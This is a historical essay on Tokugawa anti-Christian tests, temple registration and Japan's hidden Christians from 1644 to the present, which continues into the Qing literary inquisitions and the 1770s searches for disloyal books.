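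Repeating the test each year added less information than one might expect. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 100 are secret Christians, and 60 of those are willing to step on the image. The first session exposes the other 40. Every year after that, all 960 remaining villagers step on the image, although 60 of them are Christians. The inspector sees a perfect record because the first session removed the only believers the test could catch. Nobody knows the real proportions, and some believers might lose their nerve in a later year, but after the first few rounds officials could learn very little from the test about who believed.

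The oaths had a stranger flaw. Inoue mentions two kinds, "Japanese" and "Southern barbarian", the latter being the usual term for the Spanish and Portuguese. The second kind called on the Christian God and the saints to punish the signer if he had not really given up Christianity, so only someone who still believed had reason to fear breaking it.

Nogueira Ramos thinks the officials mostly did not mind. In his view, they wanted formal compliance and did not intend to find out what their subjects believed, and he warns against comparing them with the inquisitions of Spain and Portugal. The report on Mie supports him, as does the certificate, which stated that a person belonged to a temple but not whether he knew anything of its teaching.

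Sessō Sōsai, a Zen monk who preached in Nagasaki in the 1640s, was an exception. He argued directly against Christian beliefs, especially in miracles and an all-powerful God. He thought people who had renounced Christianity only outwardly might revert at any moment, as they had at Shimabara. The shogunate did not build its system on this kind of persuasion, which would have required many priests able to argue against Christianity at a time when many villages were getting their first priest.

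By the shogunate's own standard, the tests achieved much of their purpose. They kept Christianity out of public life and obliged every remaining believer to behave as a Buddhist in front of the neighbours. This leaves aside how believers lived with that obligation and how the tests affected the great majority, who had never been Christian but now had to belong to a temple.

### Buddhists by habit

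Historians broadly agree that temple registration tied nearly every household in Japan to Buddhism. Nam-lin Hur's *Death and Social Order in Tokugawa Japan* (2007) traces what he calls the funerary patron household system from the early seventeenth century to the end of the nineteenth. In his account, the campaign against Christians attached each family to a temple, and funeral rites for its dead kept it there. Tamamuro gives a similar account but puts more emphasis on coercion and greed.

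Conviction and doctrine had little to do with how parishioners first became tied to a temple. Tamamuro finds that many simply picked the nearest one. The system was awkward for Buddhists with strong convictions. In 1737 Tanaka Sahei, a high-ranking samurai in Kumamoto, tried to leave his family's Zen temple. He had been ill for years, no medicine had helped, and a priest from a Nichiren temple had cured him. He wanted to join that priest's temple and offered to leave his adopted son as a parishioner of the old one. The Zen temple refused to release him. It replied that it had done nothing wrong, that a hundred-year bond could not be broken because of one illness, and that a parishioner depended on his temple for proof that he belonged to no evil sect. Sahei had the sort of religious experience that might make someone a sincere Buddhist, but under the rules it was an administrative problem,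 while the Fuju-fuse, who were certainly sincere, had been treated as criminals.

Commoners had begun to seek Buddhist funerals before Christianity was banned, so compulsion doesn't fully explain their attachment to temples. On Mount Kōya, a monastic centre near Osaka, one subtemple kept records of people who paid for monthly rites for their dead relatives. Its entries from Sagami, Riemon's province, rose from one in 1536–1540 to 407 in the 1580s. Part of that increase reflects a fashion for pilgrimage, but pilgrims would not have paid for a rite that meant nothing to them. Without the campaign against Christianity, many villages would probably have acquired temples anyway, though more slowly, and villagers would have found it easier to leave them.

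Evidence from after the system ended also points to lasting habit. The Meiji government abolished temple registration during a campaign against Buddhism. Families could then leave, but most stayed because their ancestors' graves were at the temple and someone had to hold the services. According to *Parish (Danka, Terauke) System in Japan*, an encyclopedia entry, parish temples still make up over 90 percent of the country's Buddhist temples. Tamamuro adds that most Japanese see them only as places for funerals and memorial rites, and that their faith in Buddhism is not very strong. This is his impression rather than a survey result, though he spent his career studying temple records.

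He also thinks the bond is finally breaking because young people have left the countryside for the cities, which has little to do with belief. By 2009, nearly thirty percent of rural temples had no resident priest.

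## The hidden Christians, 1644 to the present

The registers that tied Japanese households to Buddhist temples listed tens of thousands of hidden Christians as Buddhists. These Christians baptised their children in secret, and most lived in farming and fishing villages around Nagasaki and on the islands off western Kyushu. When some of them revealed themselves to a French missionary in 1865, they had lived without a priest for more than two centuries.

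### A church run by villagers

The early mission had trained Japanese laymen to do much of a priest's work. Nosco describes two offices, both modelled on posts in Zen temples. The *dōjuku* shaved their heads, wore cassocks, taught and preached, and some hoped to become priests. The Jesuits had 260 of them in 1604. The *kanbō*, who could marry, instructed congregations, visited the sick, held funerals and baptised in emergencies. Much of this took place in believers' homes, so when these men took charge after the expulsions of 1614, congregations were already used to worshipping in farmhouses.

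Later communities divided the work among several leaders, whose titles varied from place to place. MLIT's *Two Hundred and Sixty Years of Silence* gives a common set: the *chōkata* looked after the calendar and the prayers, the *mizukata* baptised, and the *kikiyaku* went among the faithful. Nosco thinks that communities made these duties overlap so that as little knowledge as possible would be lost if a leader died before training a successor. The Hayashi family of Urakami, a village just north of Nagasaki, guided more than 700 households in three settlements.

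Of the seven Catholic sacraments, believers preserved baptism best, since it does not strictly need a priest. In 1806 officials reported that villagers in Amakusa prepared water for "Deusu", recited words over it, marked a cross on the child's forehead, gave the child a second name and had the child drink the water. Drinking the water is not part of the Catholic rite. When someone died, believers held their own short service just before or after the compulsory Buddhist funeral.

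Nosco finds no sign that the communities sought converts, and very little evidence that they were in contact with one another. Their isolation limited the damage from any arrest, but it also left each village's mistakes uncorrected.

### Dates, prayers and disguised images

Around Nagasaki, believers used a calendar named after Sebastian (Basuchan), a Japanese martyr. In the legend, his teacher died before explaining how to work out the holy days, so Sebastian fasted for twenty-one days until the teacher appeared in a vision and finished the lesson. In Sotome, a coastal district northwest of Nagasaki, Easter was the first Sunday after the twentieth day following the spring equinox, and Lent began forty-six days before that. Because this rule doesn't use the phases of the moon, as the Catholic one does, it always puts Easter in mid-April and is often wrong by a week or more. In 1865 it gives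 16 April, which was also Easter Sunday in Rome.

The prayers that missionaries had translated into Japanese survived best. Nosco compares the Lord's Prayer as printed in Japanese in 1600 with the versions recited centuries later in Sotome and on the island of Ikitsuki, whose people had no contact with each other. The opening address to "our parent" in heaven differs only in the honorific. The Latin Hail Mary changed much more. *Ave Maria gratia plena* became *Ante Mariya karassa binno* on Ikitsuki and *Abe Mariya kashiyabena* in the Gotō Islands. Elsewhere the word for the Eucharist turned into a Japanese phrase meaning "eight days seven nights". Memorizing the prayers protected them from officials, as it had the Chinese *Songs*, but people kept reciting the sounds of the foreign prayers long after anyone understood them.

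The Jesuits' booklet on contrition helped believers live with the annual tests. They recited its prayer after stepping on an image or visiting a temple, and at deathbeds in place of the last rites. The booklet did not circulate on Ikitsuki or neighbouring Hirado, but Nosco mentions other rites that believers devised to undo the defilement of a Buddhist funeral. The image-trampling test depended on Christians finding the act unbearable, but those with a remedy at home might find it only distressing and could do it again the next year.

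Believers also owned things that looked Buddhist, most famously statues of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of mercy, holding a child, which they venerated as Mary. A Nagasaki interpreter told of escorting a Dutchman who saw a pilgrim carrying such a statue and took it for a figure from his own religion. Finding one in a search would often prove nothing, because an ordinary Buddhist might own the same statue. Nosco notes that believers apparently never used the name "Maria Kannon" that museums now give these figures. The Nagasaki magistrate's office listed some it had confiscated as the villagers' "Hanta Maruya", or Santa Maria.

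### Arrests and acquittals, 1657 to 1856

In the mid-seventeenth century, hidden Christians still lived in many parts of Japan. MLIT's *The Ban on Christianity and the Secret Transmission of the Faith* describes campaigns against them in the 1650s and 1660s at Kōri near Nagasaki, Bungo in eastern Kyushu, and Nōbi in central Japan. Afterwards, few remained outside the Nagasaki region. Nosco finds no case of persecution between 1698 and 1789.

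The next discovery came in Urakami. In 1790, according to MLIT's *The Age of Hiding*, officials arrested 19 people whom a village headman had accused, but acquitted them for lack of evidence. Two years later the shogunate abolished its office for investigating religion, but more arrests followed in Urakami between 1792 and 1794.

The largest case began in 1805 in the Amakusa islands, where many of the rebels of 1637 had come from. Peasants in the village of Imatomi killed a cow and offered its meat and blood at a Buddhist altar. The investigation that followed uncovered about 5,200 Christians in four villages. Officials treated their offence as a minor heresy and eventually released them all. The officials presumably chose this label because a charge of Christianity would have obliged them to punish several thousand farmers and to explain how temples had certified those farmers as Buddhists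 for a century and a half.

Around 1840 an informer led officials to leaders in Urakami, who were also acquitted. Harsher arrests began there in 1856. Officials imprisoned the *chōkata*, Hayashi Kichizō, along with others and tortured him, and much of what historians know about how the community worked comes from his testimony. *The Urakami Incidents and the Struggle for Religious Toleration* (Burkman 1974), citing an earlier historian, reports that the authorities executed some Urakami residents in that decade, but MLIT mentions only imprisonment and torture, and Nosco puts the last executions in 1697. Officials again recorded the case as involving an unspecified "foreign religion".

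### Why officials did not look harder

Nosco doubts that the authorities were ever deceived. Five thousand people in four villages could not have hidden their religion from the priests who buried them, and Amakusa was supposed to be under special watch. He concludes that once the government relaxed enforcement at the end of the seventeenth century, believers had something like privacy, which officials granted in practice but never acknowledged as a right.

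This is an inference from the size of the communities. A temple priest may have known a great deal that he never told the magistrate, so local knowledge doesn't prove that the shogunate knew. But the leniency after 1790 fits Nosco's view, because magistrates who had stumbled on thousands of Christians chose to let them go.

*Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan* attributes this tolerance partly to what officials stood to lose by exposing hidden Christians. The clearest example is the migration that began in 1797, when the Ōmura domain agreed to send surplus people to the Gotō Islands, whose lord badly needed farmers. Thousands of the settlers were hidden Christians from Sotome, and Nosco reports that officials uncovered none of them during the move. Exposing them would have deprived the Gotō lord of his new taxpayers and embarrassed the Ōmura lord.

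By 1700, foreign invasion and revolt by Christian lords were also no longer serious threats. Christians had not taken part in a major revolt since 1638, and they took care to be good neighbours and pay their taxes. Magistrates, like the priests and headmen, risked exposing their own negligence if they reported a large group of hidden Christians, so only a newly appointed magistrate could do so without embarrassment.

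None of this made believers safe. A headman's grudge or the slaughter of a cow could bring back the interrogators at any time, and the leaders of Urakami faced arrest several times in seventy years.

### The meeting at Ōura

After Japan signed treaties with the Western powers in the 1850s, foreigners could build churches for their own use in the treaty ports. French priests opened one at Ōura, in the foreign quarter of Nagasaki, in February 1865 and dedicated it to the 26 martyrs of 1597. They kept it locked because Japanese visitors would have provoked the authorities.

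On 17 March one of them, Bernard Petitjean, saw twelve to fifteen men, women and children at the door and let them in. While he prayed, three women knelt beside him, and one whispered that everyone there had the same heart as he did. She said they came from Urakami, where nearly everyone believed the same, and asked where the image of Mary was. The Catholic Church was then seventeen days into Lent, and another visitor told him that they were keeping the season of sorrow, meaning Lent, and asked whether he kept it too.

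About 1,300 people from Urakami came forward over the next few months, along with a similar number from the mountains nearby. They also tested the priests. Two months after the first meeting, a baptiser known as Pierre asked the missionaries whether they recognised the great chief of the kingdom of Rome and whether they had children. He accepted them only after they gave the answers a Catholic priest should give.

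The missionaries visited Urakami at night, in breach of the treaties, and villagers set up four secret chapels. The villagers had survived by outwardly practicing Buddhism, but Burkman writes that Petitjean and his colleagues taught that a Christian must not conform to another religion even in appearance. Buddhist priests had already complained that the villagers would not pay for a new temple roof, and the authorities had done nothing. But in 1867, families began to bury their dead without the temple monk and openly told the headman what they believed.

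In the summer of 1867, according to MLIT's *The Last Major Arrest*, the Nagasaki magistrate sent 170 officers to raid the chapels, and they arrested 68 people. Twenty-one renounced the faith after one hard interrogation in September. The French minister, Léon Roches, negotiated the release of the rest, on condition that the police watch them and the missionaries leave them alone.

### Exile and the end of the public ban

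The shogunate fell a few weeks later. The new Meiji government based its authority on the emperor and on Shinto, and in 1868 it put up its own signboards against Christianity. That year it exiled 114 leading villagers from Urakami to three distant domains. By 1870 it had banished 3,394 people, practically the whole community, to 20 domains, where officials put them to hard labour and pressed them to convert, sometimes by torture. On Hisaka, one of the Gotō Islands, officials crammed about 200 Christians into a room of about 20 square metres for eight months, and 42 died.

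MLIT reports that 613 of the Urakami exiles, roughly one in six, died and 2,911 came home. Together these are 130 more people than were banished, perhaps because of births in exile. MLIT's *The Lifting of the Ban on Christianity* counts only about 1,930 returning in 1873, perhaps because it omits people who had recanted and returned earlier. The Edo shoguns' magistrates had done nothing on the scale of this exile in Urakami in the previous eighty years.

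On 24 February 1873 the government ordered the removal of the signboards, and in March it told the prefectures to send the exiles home. It did not announce that Christianity was legal. Japan had no guarantee of freedom of belief until the constitution of 1889, which granted it only "within limits not prejudicial to peace and order".

Historians have usually credited Western pressure for the change in religious policy. Foreign ministers protested at the exile of Urakami's villagers, and when a Japanese delegation under Iwakura Tomomi toured America and Europe from 1871 to renegotiate the treaties, its hosts raised the subject wherever it went. Burkman thinks this overstates the foreigners' part. The government had adopted its strict policy in 1868 to unite the country behind a new and insecure regime, and Buddhists and Western-influenced intellectuals at home were calling for change before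 the delegation left. In his account, diplomacy only hastened the change, once Japan's new rulers were sure of their power.

The timing fits his argument, since the same powers had protested just as strongly in 1868 and 1870 without success. But it doesn't show that the government would have acted in 1873 without foreign pressure. By this time the ban had support among people who had probably never met a Christian. When the new government asked the lords about lifting it, most replied that people had so long thought of Christianity as heresy that ending the ban too easily could cause fear and make their domains hard to govern.

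### How much each generation kept

MLIT estimates that about 30,000 people passed the faith on in secret. The Jesuits had claimed about 300,000 believers before the ban. From 1614 to 1865 is about ten generations of twenty-five years, so if each generation was a fixed fraction *r* of the size of the one before,

300,000 × *r*¹⁰ = 30,000

and *r* is the tenth root of 0.1, or about 0.79. On average, each generation kept 79 percent of the last one's number. The result depends on how one counts. Nosco remarks that nearly every account of the hidden Christians speaks of "seven generations", which would lower the figure to 72 percent.

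The average is misleading because the losses were uneven. At a steady 79 percent, about 189,000 Christians would have remained in 1664. Nosco estimates that at most 150,000 ever went underground, and the arrests of the 1650s and 1660s then removed or scattered most of those outside the Nagasaki region. Much of the fall therefore happened within two generations, when people renounced the faith under threat and isolated believers lost touch with one another.

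Retention after that must have been much better. Nobody knows how many hidden Christians were left in 1670, but if there were 100,000, retention averaged 86 percent per generation over the eight generations up to 1865. If there were 60,000, it averaged 92 percent, and if there were 40,000, 96 percent.

Even these figures measure the size of the community, not how many of its children stayed Christian. A community with large families can lose some members to another religion without shrinking. If the Christian villages would otherwise have grown by a tenth each generation, a net figure of 96 percent would mean that about one child in eight left. Such growth is likely, since Ōmura had enough surplus people to send thousands to the Gotō Islands.

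Another major reason for the high later figure is which communities had survived. A lone Christian family in a Buddhist town had to marry outside the faith and hide from its neighbours, and most such families were gone by 1700. The survivors lived in villages where nearly everyone was Christian. In Kuran's model, people conform partly because they can't tell who agrees with them. Villagers in Imatomi or Urakami could tell, and their children grew up among neighbours who said the same prayers.

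### Whether it was still Christianity

Many scholars think the faith these villages preserved had become a different religion. In *生月のかくれキリシタン研究*, a study of Ikitsuki, the sociologist of religion Sakai (1990) describes a layered mixture of Catholicism, Buddhism, Shinto and folk belief. He attributes the mixture to the early loss of the missionaries, which left farmers who had not yet grasped Catholic doctrine posing as Buddhists in a society with many gods. Japan Past & Present's *Japan's Hidden Christians* quotes the scholar Miyazaki Kentarō, who judged that the faith of those who never rejoined the Church "became Japanese through and through". The historian Kataoka Yakichi, whom Nosco cites, thought the Buddhist disguise gradually became a real part of the religion as people forgot its purpose.

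The best evidence is a book of sacred stories called *The Beginning of Heaven and Earth* (*Tenchi hajimari no koto*). It includes the Garden of Eden, the birth of Jesus, the Last Judgement and a version of Noah's flood. In this version, God warns a man called Pope-Martyr that the world will drown when the eyes of the temple's guardian dogs turn red. Some children paint the eyes red as a prank, and Pope-Martyr escapes with his six children in a dugout canoe.

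In Meiji University's *"Hidden Christians" recognized as a World Heritage*, Yuko Shimizu accepts that this kind of mixing happened in some places, especially Ikitsuki, but argues that it does not describe Urakami. Before the ban, Nagasaki had about 25,000 people, all of them Christian, and many missionaries and well-organised brotherhoods. The villagers nearby therefore started with a better grounding in the faith. Their leaders owned a manuscript of the booklet on contrition and taught people to recite it. A survey in the 1910s or 1920s found people in their seventies, born under the ban, who could still recite it perfectly. Petitjean wrote that the villagers had baptism, prayer and penance. Shimizu also takes their first words to him as evidence that they knew they belonged to a wider church with Christ at its head.

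Shimizu's case for Urakami is good but not conclusive. The villagers gave Petitjean *The Beginning of Heaven and Earth* along with more orthodox texts, and their leader, Kichizō, testified that at Christmas families put fresh fish and sake before the Buddha and fed their cattle extra rice or barley. Petitjean had come hoping to find descendants of the martyrs. He was inclined to think well of the villagers and considered the errors in the stories unimportant. Shimizu grants that reciting a doctrine is different from understanding it, and that the villagers did not know that penance normally requires a priest. Their later willingness to go into exile shows how strongly they believed in 1870, but by then French priests had been teaching them for five years.

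Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different people at different times. The evidence for Urakami is mostly from the 1860s, while much of the evidence for Ikitsuki comes from twentieth-century fieldwork among families who had turned down the Catholic Church and whose religion had a few more generations to change. Villagers whose religion had moved furthest from Rome's were probably also the least likely to rejoin. Ikitsuki's religion may well have been more mixed than Urakami's in 1865 too, but the contrast was smaller then than modern studies suggest.

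By Nosco's standard, belief in one of the ancient creeds, some of the villagers of 1865 were Christians and others were not.

### Those who stayed apart

Many hidden Christians did not rejoin the Church once it was safe to be Catholic. Nosco thinks probably no more than half did. MLIT, in a Chinese-language page on the communities, says most rejoined, while others became ordinary Buddhists or Shintoists, some because they were attached to a temple that had quietly tolerated them. Japan Search's *Crypto-Christians (senpuku Kirishitan)* says most of those whom Petitjean met became Catholics, which could be true of Urakami but not of the islands.

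Researchers call those who kept the old practices after 1873 Kakure Kirishitan, and Catholics called them "separated". They called themselves "here" and the Catholics "there". Kataoka gave several reasons why they stayed outside the Church. The French priests, who often looked down on Japanese customs, did not seem to them like the heirs of the missionaries their ancestors had known. Village leaders were reluctant to give up the great authority they had held under the ban. Generations of shared danger had also bound families closely to one another. The last sizable group to join the Church, 104 people, did so in October 1939.

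MLIT estimates that more than 30,000 people still stayed apart in the late 1920s or 1930s. That is as many as the whole hidden community under the ban, but both estimates can be right because Japan's population had nearly doubled since 1873. Burkman cites a 1968 figure of 33,000 and a sociologist's forecast that migration to the cities would end the groups within ten years. The groups lasted longer than that, but by 1999 only about 1,000 to 1,500 people remained.

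If those numbers are even roughly correct, the communities lost more than nine-tenths of their members in a few decades of complete religious freedom, a far steeper fall than in the last two centuries of the ban. MLIT blames social change and ageing. Young people moved away, as they did from the Buddhist temples. Nosco adds that secrecy had become part of the religion's meaning, and some members told researchers after the Second World War that they no longer knew why their ancestors had gone into hiding.

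Groups survive on Ikitsuki, in Sotome and in parts of the Gotō Islands. In 2018 UNESCO made twelve hidden Christian sites in the region a World Heritage property. In KUNC's *Driven Underground Years Ago, Japan's Hidden Christians Maintain Faith* (2015), a believer named Funabara sings some of the old songs for a reporter in the government office where he works. Some are in Latin, and Funabara had trouble remembering them, so Shigeo Nakazono, a local museum curator, helped him. Nakazono says much of the missionaries' teaching has been lost, but the songs are still close to what one might have heard in sixteenth-century Spain.

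## The Qing literary inquisitions, 1661 to 1788

A Tokugawa inspector could test a villager for Christianity in a day by making him step on an image of Christ or Mary. Qing officials were looking for disloyalty in writing, and an offending sentence might be decades old before anyone complained about it. They depended on readers to report such sentences, and those readers usually had something to gain. For about a century the emperors dealt with these complaints case by case, but from 1774 the Qianlong Emperor had officials search the country's books for disloyal writing.

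### Why Ming history was dangerous

The Manchus were a small minority, and their claim to rule depended on their account of how the Ming fell. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, and the Ming emperor hanged himself. The Manchus drove the rebels out, claimed to have avenged the Ming, and declared that Heaven had given them the empire. But Ming princes kept up rival courts in the south until 1662. Chinese writers dated events by the reign name of the current emperor, so anyone who wrote about those eighteen years had to choose between the Qing and the Ming. The year 1651 was the eighth year of Shunzhi in a Qing book and the fifth year of Yongli in a loyalist one.

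Earlier history was also awkward for the Qing. Nurhaci, who laid the dynasty's foundations, had held Ming military titles before he turned against the Ming, and Ming accounts of this made the Qing look like a family of rebellious officers. The Manchus were also descended from the Jurchens, who had conquered northern China in the twelfth century. Schneider's *Forbidden Books* (2024) reproduces a sixteenth-century geography that counts the Jurchens among the "barbarians of the four directions" and describes them as fond of stealing. Ming authors used several words for barbarians, chiefly *hu*, *lu*, *yi* and *di*. Schneider notes that nearly every Chinese scholar's library still held books of this kind long after the conquest had made it unwise to write new ones.

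The insult had political consequences, because if civilised people ought not to live under barbarians, good government could never make a Manchu emperor legitimate. In *清朝“文治”政策再研究*, a study of Qing cultural policy, Yang Nianqun (2019) thinks the emperors admired Chinese culture and felt inferior to it, so they punished scholars for ordinary remarks. Such feelings are hard to document, and the emperors had more solid reasons to be afraid. In 1673 Wu Sangui, a Chinese general who had helped the Manchus conquer the south, rebelled under the slogan of restoring the Ming and eliminating the barbarians. The Kangxi Emperor needed eight years to put the rebellion down.

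Kangxi also wanted a history of the Ming written under his supervision. In 1679 he held a special examination for famous scholars and set those who passed to compiling it. They needed documents that private families owned. According to Okamoto's *The Situation of Chinese Censorship under Emperor Yongzheng*, Kangxi therefore declared in 1681 that older collections were lawful even if they used the reign names of the Ming princes, and that his historians need not avoid words like *yi* and *lu*. An author who relied on this declaration could still be beheaded thirty years later.

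### The Zhuang family's history

The first major case began in 1661, when Kangxi was a child and four Manchu regents governed for him. Zhuang Tinglong, the blind son of a rich family in Zhejiang province, had bought an unpublished history of the Ming from the heirs of a Ming minister. He hired scholars to continue it to the fall of the dynasty but died before publishing it, and his father had it printed around 1660. The book used the Southern Ming courts' reign names for years after 1644 and called early Manchu rulers by their personal names.

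Wu Zhirong, a former magistrate dismissed for corruption, tried to extort money from the family. The father bribed local officials to ignore him and published a new edition without the worst passages. Wu then took a copy of the first edition to Beijing.

By 1663 the government had executed about seventy people. Liguan Wang (2024), in *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty*, reports that eleven of the fourteen people who had worked on the text died by slicing, the slowest and most shameful punishment in the law. Executioners beheaded block carvers, printers, booksellers and people who had only bought the book. Officials lost their posts for failing to notice the book. Zhuang Tinglong had died years before, so the authorities dug up his body and destroyed it. Wu received part of the family's confiscated property.

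Three well-known scholars escaped. The family had listed them as contributors without asking, and they had reported the book before Wu did. Everyone who handled books could see that it was safest to complain first. But the book had been on sale for about a year, and local officials who knew about it had taken bribes to ignore it. Wu, who was disgraced and had little to lose, finally went over their heads.

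### Dai Mingshi's letter

Dai Mingshi was a teacher and essayist from Anhui province. In 1702 one of his students printed his collected writings, the *Nanshan Collection*. In one letter, Dai regretted that the records of the southern Ming courts were disappearing. He used the reign names of those courts and compared the courts to earlier dynasties that historians still treated as legitimate after they had lost most of their territory. He had taken some of his information from a memoir by Fang Xiaobiao, who came from the same county.

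The book circulated without trouble for nine years after 1702. In 1709 Dai placed second in the empire in the highest civil service examination and joined the Hanlin Academy, the court's body of scholars. In 1711 Zhao Shenqiao, a head of the Censorate, the office that investigated officials, accused Dai, who now held a court post, of reckless writing over the same text.

The Board of Punishments, the ministry of justice, proposed slicing Dai to death and executing his adult male relatives. About three hundred people were at risk. Kangxi took more than a year to decide, then reduced the sentences, and Dai was the only person executed, in 1713. Officials dug up Fang Xiaobiao's corpse and mutilated it, and exiled his family to the far northeast. Fang Bao, whose name appeared on a preface, went to prison, but the emperor admired his prose and later employed him at court.

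Dai had not called for rebellion. Both he and Kangxi wanted a record of the Ming's last years, but Dai wanted private scholars to write it and treated the southern courts as real governments. Kangxi's declaration of 1681 had covered older books and the court's own historians, but Dai was writing a new book outside the court.

### The Yongzheng Emperor's rebuttal

The Yongzheng Emperor, who succeeded Kangxi in 1722, had rivals at court and among his brothers, and Okamoto regards many of his trials for writing as attacks on political enemies. After the emperor turned against the general Nian Gengyao, he also punished the general's associates, including Qian Mingshi, whose only offense was writing a poem praising Nian. The emperor sent Qian a tablet to hang over his gate that named him a criminal against Confucian teaching, ordered senior officials to write poems ridiculing him, and published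 the poems as a book.

The next case began with Zeng Jing, a village schoolteacher in Hunan province who had failed the examinations and blamed many of the country's ills on Manchu rule. He had found support for this view in the work of Lü Liuliang (1629–1683), a scholar who refused to serve the Qing and edited popular collections of model examination essays. Lü's comments on the essays included his views on the difference between Chinese and barbarians, so students preparing for government careers had been reading these views for decades.

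In 1728 Zeng sent his student Zhang Xi to Xi'an with a letter for Yue Zhongqi, who governed Shaanxi and Sichuan. Yue shared a surname with Yue Fei, a twelfth-century general famous for fighting the Jurchens, and Zeng believed Yue was his descendant and could be talked into rebelling. The letter accused the emperor of plotting against his father, killing his brothers, greed, drunkenness and lust. Yue tortured Zhang but learned nothing, so he pretended to join the plot and swore an oath with him. Zhang then gave him the names of the others involved.

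The emperor sent Zeng a long series of written questions, many of them arguments in themselves. Zeng wrote back that he had been wrong, and he wrote an essay praising the dynasty. The emperor pardoned both men and printed the questions, the answers, the essay and his own edicts as *A Record of Great Righteousness to Awaken the Deluded* (*Dayi juemi lu*). He ordered a copy for every prefectural and county school so that all students would know it, and officials in charge of schools faced punishment if a copy was missing. He also sent Zeng back to Hunan to help teach people the lesson.

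He argued that Heaven gives the empire to whoever has the virtue to rule it. He said the word *yi* referred to a place of origin, and ancient texts placed the sage king Shun among the eastern *yi* and King Wen of Zhou among the western ones. In Okamoto's summary, the emperor held that the line between Chinese and barbarian had moved over time and that the Qing had made the Chinese people better off. Li Si had wanted scholars to stop arguing from ancient precedent, but the emperor tried to refute them with it.

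The Yongzheng emperor treated the dead scholar Lü Liuliang much more harshly than the living conspirator Zeng Jing. Officials exhumed and mutilated the corpses of Lü and his eldest son, executed another son, and sent other relatives to Ningguta in the northeast as slaves. The emperor had asked degree-holders throughout the empire whether they agreed with the proposed punishment. Qi Zhouhua, who asked for mercy, went to prison, and Qianlong's officials executed him in the 1760s over his writings.

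Okamoto writes that the emperor banned Lü's works as treasonous but rejected proposals to burn them. The emperor reasoned that if officials destroyed every copy, people who had never seen the books would imagine they contained the deepest wisdom of the sages and mourn their loss. He had scholars write a point-by-point refutation instead.

Nobody can measure how many people the emperor persuaded. His chief exhibit was Zeng, who changed his mind in prison while facing death by slicing. Kuran's model predicts that people in that situation will say what the government wants. The book also described in detail the accusations it answered. A student in a remote county who had never heard that the emperor might have murdered his brothers could now read the story in his school library, in a book with the emperor's name on it.

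The Yongzheng Emperor, who had promised that his descendants would not punish Zeng for his earlier crimes, died in October 1735. Within months his son, the Qianlong Emperor, had Zeng and Zhang sliced to death and recalled Yongzheng's book. Qianlong explained that Yongzheng had pardoned an insult to himself but punished Lü for insulting Yongzheng's father, Kangxi, so he, as a dutiful son, should likewise punish the insult to Yongzheng. The historian Jonathan Spence, who wrote a book about the case, thought both emperors had miscalculated, because people remembered the rumours and forgot Yongzheng's denials, and then took the recall as a sign that the rumours were true.

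### A call for rare books

Liguan Wang dates the turn to stricter control to 1751, when officials in Guizhou found copies of a document criticising the emperor. It was presented as a memorial (a formal report to the throne) by Sun Jiagan, a respected minister, and the forger had added the emperor's replies in red ink. People from Hubei to Guizhou had copied it. Over two years of investigation, the governors of Shandong and Jiangxi lost their posts for handling the matter badly. One large collection of Qianlong's inquisition records contains about eighty cases, nearly all from after this affair. The timing is the only evidence that the affair caused the stricter control, but officials did learn from it that mishandling suspicious writing could end their careers.

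Governors were therefore afraid of books when the Complete Library project began. Huang Qiongyi's study of the emperor's edicts, *乾隆上諭對《四庫全書》編纂的影響*, dates the call for rare works to early 1772 and the opening of the compiling office to 1773. Officials were to buy books from shops at the market price, pay for prints from privately owned blocks, and copy manuscripts and return the originals to their owners. The emperor did not want examination essays, collections of letters or ordinary family genealogies. By 1774 five provinces had set up book bureaus, staffed largely by local education officials. These officials knew which families had libraries because they were exempt from the Qing rule against serving in one's home region.

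The first lists of books disappointed the Qianlong emperor. They contained mostly recent works and few by famous scholars of earlier dynasties, and he concluded that governors and owners feared prosecution. In 1773 he tried to reassure them in an edict. Older writers naturally had the prejudices of their time, he wrote, and these had nothing to do with the present. He asked how an emperor whom the whole world trusted could request books and then punish their owners for small flaws in them.

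According to Liguan Wang, he also wrote secretly to the governors of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the two provinces richest in books. He told them that owners were still not to blame, but that the governors should not leave offensive works in circulation to confuse later scholars. The governors did little in response.

In 1774 the Qianlong emperor lost patience. The provinces had submitted more than ten thousand titles without reporting a single offensive one. He thought this impossible, given how many private histories people had written at the end of the Ming, and he criticised ten senior officials by name. Six governors replied that they had still found nothing.

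Li Shiyao, who governed Guangdong and Guangxi, was the first to report results. His officers had found writings by Qu Dajun, a Ming loyalist poet who had died in 1696, in the possession of a student, a bookseller and Qu's relatives. Li wanted to let off the student and the bookseller, who had handed their books over, but recommended death for the relatives, who had knowingly kept works the government had already banned. The emperor told him to destroy the books and leave everyone alone, which encouraged others to come forward.

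### From a family's shelf to the fire

Liguan Wang reconstructs the normal procedure from edicts and officials' reports:

1. Local officials posted notices that described the kinds of books, and sometimes the titles, that people had to hand in. They also searched for books themselves.
2. Staff in the province read what came in and marked the offending passages.
3. The governor sent the books to Beijing with a report and collected any printing blocks he could find.
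4. Reviewers in the capital decided whether to destroy the whole book, remove some pages or passages, or let it pass.
5. The court sent the titles of condemned books back to every province, and the search began again for other copies.

The last step widened the search, because when a private history turned up in Guangdong, officials in every other province had to look for it too. Schneider points out that churches in Europe often burned books in public, as if executing a criminal, while the Qing burned them secretly in the capital. Burning them in secret avoided drawing attention to offensive passages that nobody had heard of. Officials also smashed or planed down some stone inscriptions and used many confiscated printing blocks as firewood. Losing the blocks mattered more than losing a few copies, because one set could print thousands of copies, and carving a new set took money and the help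 of craftsmen who might talk.

Few books were turned in until late 1776. Then Haicheng, the governor of Jiangxi, reported that he had sent more than 8,000 volumes of offensive books to Beijing. He had offered owners and booksellers twice the normal price. In January 1777 the emperor forwarded the report to the governors of Zhejiang and Jiangsu and told them that, compared with Jiangxi, they were obviously not trying. Yang Kui, the governor of Jiangsu, proposed sending members of the local gentry from door to door to look for books, since many families had inherited works from the late Ming that they had forgotten or could not read.

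Sanbao, his colleague in Zhejiang, found a better incentive. The province had many men waiting for posts as local education officials, and he sent them home with money to buy books from their relatives and friends. Those who brought back the most would move up the list for appointment. Between April and July 1777 Zhejiang sent 1,319 books to Beijing in nine shipments. The emperor approved the scheme and recommended it elsewhere.

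Such a reward encouraged candidates to collect as many books as possible. A candidate lost nothing by seizing a harmless book but fell behind his competitors if he returned a doubtful one to its owner. Dealers also responded to the prices. Xu Jingguo, a second-hand peddler in Jiangsu, bought suspicious books in villages and received 1.5 taels of silver (about 55 grams) for fifteen volumes. In 1779 officials investigated him because one of the works was linked to an inquisition case.

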